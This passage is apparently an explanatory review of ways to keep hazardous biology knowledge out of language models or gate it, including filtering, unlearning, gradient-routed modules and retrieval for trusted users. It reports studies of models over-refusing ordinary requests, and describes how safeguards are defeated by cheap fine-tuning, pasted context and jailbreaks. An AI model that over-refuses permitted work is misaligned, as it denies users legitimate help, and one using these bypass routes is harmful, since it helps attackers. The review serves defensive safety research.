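O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training defences in earlier tests. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights at several layers and trains them so that hazardous text produces internal activity perpendicular to what it produced before, while the activity for harmless text stays the same. This is meant to disrupt the model's processing of hazardous subjects.

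Circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well against ordinary questions. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version, and filtering did slightly better on the version without visible options. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt included 16 solved examples. Combining the two gave the best protection overall.

The difference was much larger after retraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training defences.

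The team also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with either subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because even false biology helped them recognise what a plausible answer looks like.

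Fine-tuning for ten thousand steps is only a small obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker could repeat one of these fine-tuning runs for about $50 in rented computing time. Suitable text is harder to obtain. WMDP's questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that genuinely dangerous material would take even more expertise to assemble.

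A well-organised retrievable store of the hazardous knowledge that the filter removed would also make an excellent training set for an attacker. Someone who obtained both the store and the weights could train the knowledge back into the model permanently, so the store needs at least as much protection as the weights.

### Reading what the filter left out

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the missing knowledge when a document supplied it. For each of 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question, designed so that an expert would know the answer, a layperson would struggle, and anyone could find it easily by reading the abstract. The models answered the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in their context.

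The filtered models did well on the open-book test, even though their training had left out most of the subject. This partly addresses the worry that a retrieved virology text would be as strange to such a model as invented words. But the questions were easy by design, since finding a stated fact in an abstract takes reading ability and very little biology. The test didn't require a model to combine several papers, notice a mistake in a protocol or work out which document it needed.

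The same result is a weakness when the goal is to prevent misuse, because an attacker can supply a passage too. The researchers point out that someone who has already found the passage may gain little from the model.

Circuit breaking impaired open-book performance, both on its own and when added to a filtered model. Models with this defence were less likely to give the correct answer even when the prompt contained it. This offers some protection against an attacker who supplies documents, but it would also stop an approved virologist from getting useful answers. A developer who wants a model to read hazardous documents for some users would therefore have to give them one without circuit breaking on that subject.

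No defence withstood hostile fine-tuning combined with retrieval. After the fine-tuning, every model could answer the open-book questions, including the models with both filtering and circuit breaking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that filtering limits a model's knowledge but not its ability to use dangerous information from a search tool.

### Filtering words instead of documents

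Document filters also miss hazardous fragments in otherwise harmless pages, and a model can learn from fragments alone. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens.

They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. A classifier with 224 million weights classified each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. In one variant, they masked the medical tokens, just as returned values were masked when training the lookup models. In the other, they replaced the medical tokens with a marker, which worked better.

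Rathi and Radford expressed the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model ÷ computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token replacement. The model trained with token replacement ended up predicting medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology scores fell slightly, but its scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably.

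Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, but this trend may not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that filtering misses, or from a handful of examples in its context. The experiments don't rule this out, because commercial models are much larger than any of the models tested.

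They also repeated the hostile fine-tuning. Restoring medical ability in the largest models took 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. That is a far smaller advantage for filtering than O'Brien and colleagues found over post-training defences. The experiments differ in several ways. For example, medicine appears all over the web and is hard to remove one document at a time.

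Rathi and Radford also tested whether a developer can still train a model to behave well on a subject filtered out of its pretraining data. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

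This result may look surprising, because filtering for toxicity seems to make good behaviour harder to teach. The researchers think that a model without medical training can refuse based only on whether words are unfamiliar, whereas toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words. Unfamiliarity is a crude way to recognise a subject, though. Filtered models had more trouble than ordinary ones telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might not be able to train them to discuss one and refuse the other. A model that serves approved users in only one hazardous field would need to make such distinctions itself or rely on software around it to make them.

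How well filtering works depends on the classifier. When Rathi and Radford switched a small share of its labels at random, filtering became much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but this removes more harmless text, and the model needs more training to make up for the loss.

### Pushing the subject away during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning in *DETER*. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training text, up to 20% of all tokens, and trained models on the rest. Throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, to push the model away from predicting medical text.

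The table shows how many millions of tokens of biomedical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. A higher number means more resistance to fine-tuning.

| Number of weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | *DETER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
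| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, *DETER* required more than twenty times as much fine-tuning as document filtering alone, and the ratio grew with each increase in size. Its general prediction error hardly changed, but it did somewhat worse in biology than the model with filtering alone. Gradient ascent easily damages a finished model, yet it works well here during pretraining, perhaps because ordinary training keeps repairing what each ascent step disturbs.

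Restoring the lost ability still takes little data. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the pretraining text, and every model regained the ability during Glarou and Jaggi's attacks. On medical exam questions, *DETER* lost its lead over token filtering by the end of the longest attack. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so part of the sharp rise between 224 and 521 million weights could be chance.

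These amounts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens used in the attack on *Deep Ignorance*, mainly because the two teams set different goals for the attacker. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to match a small model's predictions of medical papers, which partly means learning how such papers are written. The attacker in O'Brien and colleagues' study had to get the model to answer specialised questions correctly. Neither number measures how much text it would take to make a large model useful to someone planning an attack.

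### When the missing data is public

Protein language models are a harder case for filtering. They learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, and researchers use them to predict how mutations affect proteins. The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers often publish the weights, and some have left viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering hurt the larger models' predictions of viral mutations more. From the smallest size to the largest, these predictions improved by 0.196 in unfiltered models and by 0.071 in filtered ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory rankings. For proteins from other organisms, both kinds of model improved by the same amount.

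Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 in computing time even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But the sequences are in public databases, and the attacker doesn't face the expense that may protect a filtered language model. In this field, filtering does little unless someone also controls access to the data or the models.

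One result from the protein models supports filtering. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the others. The models hadn't learned enough about viruses in general to make up for the missing data. This suggests that withholding data on the most dangerous families could work, as long as attackers don't get that data.

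Biologists have already sorted viruses into families, which makes it fairly clear what to remove, but ordinary text has no equivalent boundaries. The classifiers used by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford look for text *about* a subject, which isn't always the text that gives a model an ability. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers haven't yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

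## Can hazardous knowledge be supplied in context to trusted users only?

The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use hazardous text placed in their context. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that this weakness could be useful to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. The company could use retrieval gating, connecting the model to databases of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues didn't build or test such a system.

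### One request, step by step

Suppose a virologist working on a vaccine at a public-health laboratory finds that her cultures of a restricted virus keep failing. She wants a model to compare her method with a protocol that the developer filtered out of the training text and placed in a gated store.

The provider first has to establish who the user is. A stolen password would defeat this check, so the programme in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) requires a phishing-resistant login. Providers may also rely on institutions to vouch for people. Under Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists, the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the other members. That is reasonable for a subscription, but in a gated system it would admit people the provider had never checked. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology requests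 models should refuse, notes that neighbouring fields verify users by institution but nobody has systematically done so for AI biosecurity.

Next, the provider decides what she may see. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes risk levels for the tools, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify those users. *BioTIER* would withhold some material on the most dangerous regulated pathogens even from verified researchers. The virologist might therefore be given documents on one virus but not another. Her stated purpose is harder to check, and an honest researcher can become dishonest after approval.

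The software then searches the store. With document-level permissions, each passage has a label listing who may read it, and the search skips passages that the user may not see. This filtering must happen before the model receives any passages, because if the software gives the model everything and tells it to keep some of it confidential, a jailbreak can extract the confidential passages. Labels get lost when someone copies a paragraph from a restricted protocol into an ordinary review article. Even with correct labels, the visible entries may be enough to work out a hidden answer, much as the lookup models rebuilt deleted facts from neighbouring entries. The index needs protection too, because its lists of numbers capture much of what the passages mean.

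Once the protocol is in the context, the model can repeat it word for word, so anyone allowed to ask about a document can in practice read it. A provider could check the answers before releasing them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends this for data used to train biological models. Researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a computing system with strict controls on what goes in and out, and could take away only statistics or vetted summaries that nobody could act on. But the virologist needs the exact quantity or timing that such a check would remove.

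The provider also logs her request, the documents retrieved and the answer. Someone who reads the log can spot a user collecting a protocol in small pieces over several weeks. The log contains the hazardous text, so it needs the same protection as the store.

When the task ends, the software removes the protocol from the context. The weights haven't changed, but copies of the protocol may remain in the conversation history, in backups, or in notes the model keeps between conversations. The virologist also has the answer, which the provider can't take back.

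### Describing the tiger afresh

Users write in the context too, and a lock on the database does nothing to stop them. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, used this fact to argue that unlearning can't by itself control what a model does. They imagine a model that knows six features and combines them into animals:

cat = ear + eye + tail

tiger = cat + big + striped

zebra = big + striped + gallops

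Suppose a developer wants to prevent all discussion of tigers and removes the concept from a model perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still has "big" and "striped" because it uses them to describe zebras. A user can describe a big striped cat, under any name, and the model can reason about it. Removing "striped" as well would make the model worse at describing zebras. Similarly, a model that had never seen the word "bomb" might work out how to make one if it had learned enough chemistry and the user described the properties of the substance.

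The researchers call this ununlearning, and write it roughly as follows:

M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

Here M is the original model, M′ is the model after unlearning, and X is the removed knowledge. With the right prompt, M′ behaves like M. The argument also applies to filtering, since no unlearning method can do better than never training on the material.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers have to screen prompts and answers regardless of what they have done to the weights. The researchers concede that screening also has limits, because whether a question is harmful depends on its setting, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. A refusal can also help the attacker by showing which of several recipes is dangerous.

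*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, and its tiger example favours its argument. In this toy world a tiger is defined entirely by its features, so a user who lists them supplies everything the model lacked. A laboratory protocol contains temperatures and timings that somebody found by trial and error. A description of the goal doesn't imply them, and a user who doesn't know them can't supply them. The argument is therefore strong against withholding ideas that follow from ordinary science, but much weaker against withholding experimental results. A model that reasons better can derive more from the science it retains, so a developer would have to test what each new model can work out.

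Retrieval gating also depends on ununlearning, because the virologist relies on the model to use knowledge it never learned. The argument does establish that the provider has to control everything that enters the context, including text that users supply.

### Open or closed weights, secret or public text

How much of that control a provider has depends on who holds the weights and who can get the text.

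| | Secret text | Public text |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed weights** | The provider controls the model and the store. The main dangers are stolen accounts, dishonest insiders and leaks. | Anyone can paste the text into a prompt. The provider can still screen prompts and answers. |
| **Open weights** | The model lacks the knowledge, and outsiders can't supply it. After a leak, anyone can train it in permanently. | Anyone can supply the text or train the model on it, and no provider is watching. |

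Gating works best with closed weights and secret text. If the weights are open, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't enforce permissions. The owner of the document store could still share documents with approved users, but those users would then have their own copies, and nobody could check how their models used them.

Restricting hazardous knowledge to trusted users is hardest when both the model's weights and the information are public. For example, Maiwald and colleagues showed that protein models can be cheaply retrained on public viral sequences. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, who wants legitimate scientists to have such data but objects to "posting it anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it." Tracked access could keep newly produced data from becoming public, but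 it can't recall what people have already downloaded.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who already has a text gains little from the model. This is convincing when the hard part is finding a fact. But a model might also reconcile several papers, adapt a method to the equipment at hand, or explain why a step failed, so the reply is more convincing for isolated facts than for methods. It also doesn't apply to secret text, which the attacker doesn't have.

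Much hazardous material is public but scattered. A memo from EBRC (2026), an engineering biology consortium, warns that AI models able to combine data across repositories create risks that the US federal biological data system was not designed to manage. A gated store would already bring some of this material together, which could make it more dangerous than the separate documents. The provider therefore has reason to restrict access to it even if every item is public.

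### Unlearned models that can't read the answer

Retrieval gating has a different problem if the developer relies on unlearning instead of filtering. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* that unlearning often stops a model from using the removed facts even when someone supplies them. They were concerned with copyright and privacy. For example, a company might have to erase a customer's records from a model's weights but still want the model to help when the customer pastes those records into a prompt.

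They tried six unlearning methods, including NPO, RMU and gradient ascent, to make two models forget 5% of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The models were Gemma-2B-IT, with two billion weights, and Qwen3-8B, with eight billion. The team then asked each model about the forgotten authors, first without the answer in the prompt and then with it.

When the prompt supplied the answer, the six unlearning methods reduced Gemma's performance by between 15.5% and 100%. One prompt stated that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and then asked where she grew up. Gemma answered Tokyo after NPO and produced meaningless syllables after RMU. UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the old ones, did the least harm but was also less effective at making the models forget.

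Peng and colleagues explain the damage by how most unlearning methods work. These methods penalise a model for producing the forgotten text, and the penalty makes no distinction between recalling the text and reading it. The team's remedy, context-aware unlearning, adds a third term to the loss:

loss = −a · (error on the forget set) + b · (error on the retain set) + c · D

D = average of KL(new model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions), with the fact supplied

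The numbers a, b and c weight the terms. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. For each forgotten fact, training now compares the new model with a frozen copy of the original while both have the fact in their context. The loss can fall when the new model fails to recall the fact from memory, but it rises when the model's predictions with the fact in context differ from the original's.

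Another language model assigned the scores in the table, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better when the fact is not supplied, and higher scores are better when it is. Each cell shows the score for the standard method first, then the score for the context-aware version.

| Model and method | Fact not supplied | Fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
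| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

RMU improved the most, and its general utility fell only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57 on Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.57 on Qwen. NPO removed slightly less knowledge than before. In an example with RMU, the repaired model also performed well when the researchers paraphrased the fact or worded it so that the model had to infer the answer. Scores fell when they put the fact in a long passage or added contradictory statements, but the context-aware versions still scored much higher than the standard ones.

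Retrieval gating needs this behaviour, but the model will read a hazardous document for anyone who supplies it. Deeb and Roger found that ordinary unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, and this method has the same weakness. A provider that keeps its weights closed could use context-aware unlearning as a substitute for filtering that takes less compute, but it would be a poor choice for weights that anyone can download. The same extra term might repair the poor reading of documents in context that O'Brien and colleagues saw after circuit breaking, but neither team tried it.

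### What companies and biologists gate today

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a working example of vetted access, but vetting changes which requests the model refuses, not which documents it is given. OpenAI described three levels in May 2026. At the default level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw. For a verified defender, the same model writes the demonstration but won't run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group under stronger checks, will also run the attack. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable. The programme still blocks help with stealing credentials or deploying malware.

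The knowledge is in the weights at all three levels, so someone who gets past the safeguards at the lowest level may get what the highest level offers. If the knowledge were instead retrieved only for approved users, someone who jailbroke the model from an unapproved account would get only what the model could work out for itself.

Tests of a later model show how one layer of such a system can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model, tested without its biological classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges), rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the safeguards in place refused throughout, so the other layers had made up for the failure.

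OpenAI has a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, and is extending access to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, May 2026). Access rules matter even more for specialised models trained on biological sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on controls outside the model.

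Biologists have also proposed restricting the data itself. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) propose Biosecurity Data Levels, which set a dataset's protection according to how dangerous it is. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* defines five levels, each with access rules and security measures. The levels are meant for training data, but a provider could also apply them to documents in a retrieval store.

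How much data to restrict is still unsettled. Pannu told Axios that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a meaningful risk, so developers make their best guess. NTI's Jaime Yassif asks whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a much broader range. Controls also cause delays. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the data levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. A week-long check of a scientist's credentials might be acceptable in a normal year, but not while a new virus is spreading.

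*BioTIER* comes closest to a policy for dividing knowledge between training and controlled access. It recommends removing one category of content from pretraining and refusing it to everyone except researchers who are testing the filter. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get a second category, and everyone could get the rest. Unlike the footnote in *Deep Ignorance*, this policy never gives approved users what the filter removed. Both this policy and the absolute prohibition that Siddiqui and colleagues favour suggest that a gated store should hold useful but moderately risky knowledge and leave out the most dangerous.

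### Who decides what to withhold

Restricting hazardous knowledge to trusted users gives power to whoever decides which users count as trusted. In June 2026 the US government took part of that decision from the companies. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press (*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026) that OpenAI was restricting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and objected to it as a long-term default. Anthropic had already taken two models offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government later let it offer one of them, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A rule based on nationality would exclude many careful virologists and admit some careless ones.

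Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a broader objection in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. The methods that keep bomb instructions from users can also withhold history and political opinion, and governments already use them to do so. The paper cites reports that Chinese regulators require developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censorship can also spread unintentionally. Western models have withheld information when people wrote to them in simplified Chinese, apparently because censorship had shaped the Chinese text available for training.

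Ball and Hackemann compare the methods by cost and depth. Filtering pretraining data is expensive but changes what a model fundamentally knows. Controls applied while a model is running are cheap and easy to alter, but superficial. They don't discuss retrieval gating, which would combine the depth of filtering with permissions that an official could change quickly, and would log who asked for what. They report, without adopting, a libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", comparable to the private networks people use to get round internet censorship. Retrieval gating would remove that protection as effectively for a student asking about Tiananmen Square as for someone planning an attack with a virus.

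Ball and Hackemann also consider the reply that censors have other tools. A government can ban a foreign model, as China has done, and in liberal democracies courts and constitutions limit what governments may suppress. They answer that such protection depends on the rule of law and on a state's ability to enforce it, and that many countries have no comparable legislation. They don't want alignment research to stop, but they call for independent audits, public tests of what models suppress, and enough competing models that no single provider decides what people can find out.

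Filters for hazardous knowledge are hard to audit because a published list of the removed documents would help attackers find dangerous text. As a precaution against this, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their own filter caught. They also note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but that none has given precise details of what it removed or how. A gated store would be easier to audit because it keeps the withheld documents in one place, where independent auditors with the right clearance could read them and check that the store contains virology and no political material.

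## Would removable parts of the network work better than retrieval?

A model that relies on a gated store has to learn a hazardous subject from a few documents each time someone asks about it. The main alternative is to train the subject into the weights but confine it to a module, a part of the network that the provider can remove. For example, ordinary users get the model without its virology module, and an approved virologist gets the complete model.

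### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing keeps knowledge of viruses from spreading through the whole network by adding a mask to the ordinary training step:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × slope of the error for that weight

The mask has a value for each pair of weight and text. If the value is 1, the weight learns from the text as usual, and if it is 0, the text doesn't change the weight. Weights that a text doesn't change can still help predict it, so a virology module can use the grammar and chemistry in the general weights without changing them.

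*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, using a version that masks the error signals passing back between layers. In one experiment, the researchers let training on the word "California" change only the weights that feed one number in the model's internal activity. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they hadn't routed those words.

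This effect is called absorption. Once a module has learned something about a subject, it helps to predict related text that nobody labelled. This reduces the error on that text, so the other weights have less to learn from it. If this works for hazardous subjects, it addresses a weakness of filtering, since a paragraph that a filter misses trains the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small region and deleted it after training. The deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of biology papers, so they repaired the model with a little more training on web text. They then retrained it on two biology papers. Its error on other biology papers was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text,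 so the method had removed some virology, though imprecisely.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation cleaner with selective gradient masking, which applies the mask to the weight updates. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the module. Training on text labelled as safe switches the module off, so the other weights learn to work without it. Text with an uncertain label updates all the weights.

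They first tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labeled as Spanish. After the team deleted the module, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the general weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

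The team then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The resulting model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and even worse than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. Wikipedia's labels apply to whole articles, so some biology probably remained after filtering. The method took up about 5% of the training computation. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, about as many as the filtered models needed, while a model unlearned with RMU needed only 13 million.

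### How GRAM works

In July 2026, a team at the software company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a larger test. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call their method gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer of a language model contains a block of simple computing units, or neurons. GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each hazardous subject, and all the groups for one subject together form its module. The rest of the network is the core. For an input x, the block then computes:

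output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the type of text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module | Every part that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core on a fixed share of batches |

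The random module keeps the core from depending on which modules are on. Before giving the model to a user, the provider deletes or switches off the modules that the user isn't allowed to access.

The core also learns from some of the hazardous text. In the main experiment, its weights were frozen for only about half of that text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, describes them as frozen whenever the model trains on it. This is a compromise, because letting the core learn from more of the text improves the model's general performance but leaves more hazardous knowledge in the model after the module is removed.

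Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text:

compute ratio = training steps the baseline took to reach this model's error ÷ steps in the baseline's full training

A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a subject as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose.

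### Many models from one training run

The first experiment trained models with 26 million weights on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters, each got a module. For comparison, the team trained five models on filtered data. One used only the other 44 topics, and the other four each added one of the special topics.

They also tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs no gradient routing. A developer trains a model on general text and freezes it, then trains a small add-on called an adapter for each subject. The adapter's output is added to that of the frozen weights W:

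output = Wx + B(Ax)

A and B are narrow grids of numbers, so an adapter has far fewer weights than the part of the model it modifies. The provider can attach the adapter or leave it off. The last method, MaxEnt, is a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to make its predictions as uncertain as possible on the text it should forget.

| Method | General topics | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
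|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never seen, because a story about aliens shares most of its language with other stories. The effect of removing a module is easier to see in the stories themselves. One opens with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound outside. GRAM had him find a small alien when the alien module was on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

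The second experiment used models with 800 million weights and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. About 40 million tokens came from each of four dual-use subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised software. The results for GRAM and LoRA were again close to those for filtering on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on the subjects that were removed. Filtering took five full training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM and LoRA each needed only as much computation as one run.

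Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on half a million tokens from each removed subject. This reversed most of MaxEnt's unlearning, but GRAM and LoRA resisted the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The attack was mild compared with that of O'Brien and colleagues, who used 305 million tokens against their filtered models.

In the third experiment, the team trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, those with a subject removed fell further behind the baseline on that subject, while their general performance stayed close to the baseline's. GRAM and LoRA showed the same pattern as filtering at every size, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attacker used half a million tokens at every size, while the training sets grew about a hundredfold. Roland and colleagues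 acknowledge that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

These ratios don't show that a model has become ignorant of the removed subjects. A 200-million-weight GRAM model had a compute ratio of 0.69 on those subjects. That equals a slowdown of about 1.4-fold on the measure Rathi and Radford used, whereas document filtering slowed their largest models 30-fold on medicine. One likely reason for the small slowdown is that virology made up only 0.25% of the baseline's training text, so the baseline had learned little specialised virology that the other models lacked.

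### Several modules and missing labels

GRAM and LoRA differed more when the researchers switched on several modules at once. GRAM predicted virology text equally well whether only the virology module was on or all four were, although it had never trained with all four on. LoRA got worse on every kind of text when all its adapters were active. A provider with four GRAM modules can therefore offer 16 combinations from one training run. The provider can also turn up a single module gradually, which smoothly raised the model's ability in that subject without affecting its performance on general text.

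The methods also differed when half the training text had no labels. The researchers treated unlabelled text as general text for filtering and LoRA, but ran and updated every part of the network on it for GRAM. In models with 400 million weights, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both alternatives. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering. Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly.

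This comparison favours GRAM, because a developer with half the labels would normally train a classifier on them and use it to label the rest. The classifier would also make mistakes, but mostly on text that is hard to recognise, whereas the labels in this experiment were missing at random. It is still unknown whether modules also absorb such text.

None of the GRAM models had instruction tuning or other post-training, which could strengthen or blur the separation between core and modules. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a practical task. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

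As with filtering, users can still paste the missing material into the context. In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could infer the missing knowledge. The reply was that the provider of a closed model can monitor the context, and that an attacker who has to feed in millions of tokens of virology is worse off than one whose model already has that knowledge in its weights. Neither point is backed by an experiment.

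### A marker that the provider controls

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, keep hazardous knowledge in the ordinary weights instead of removing it. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to use that knowledge only after a special marker.

The method starts with a finished model and continues its pretraining on biology papers, placing the marker before every sentence that a scoring program rates as hazardous. It then fine-tunes the model on hazardous questions, teaching it to answer when the marker comes just before the answer and to refuse when there is no marker. In normal use, the provider's software never writes the marker, so the model refuses these questions.

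The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model with 14 billion weights. Refusals count as wrong, so a score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Method | Hazardous biology (WMDP) | Other exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Training only on refusals made the model refuse too much. When questions had no answer options, it refused 95% of hazardous questions and 48% of ordinary virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the model refused 88% and 30%, which is better but would still frustrate a virology student.

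Refusals were more selective in versions of the model that retained more hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues argue that a model can choose more precisely which questions to refuse if it knows the answers. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Removing knowledge of a hazardous subject may therefore make a model worse at judging which topics are close to it.

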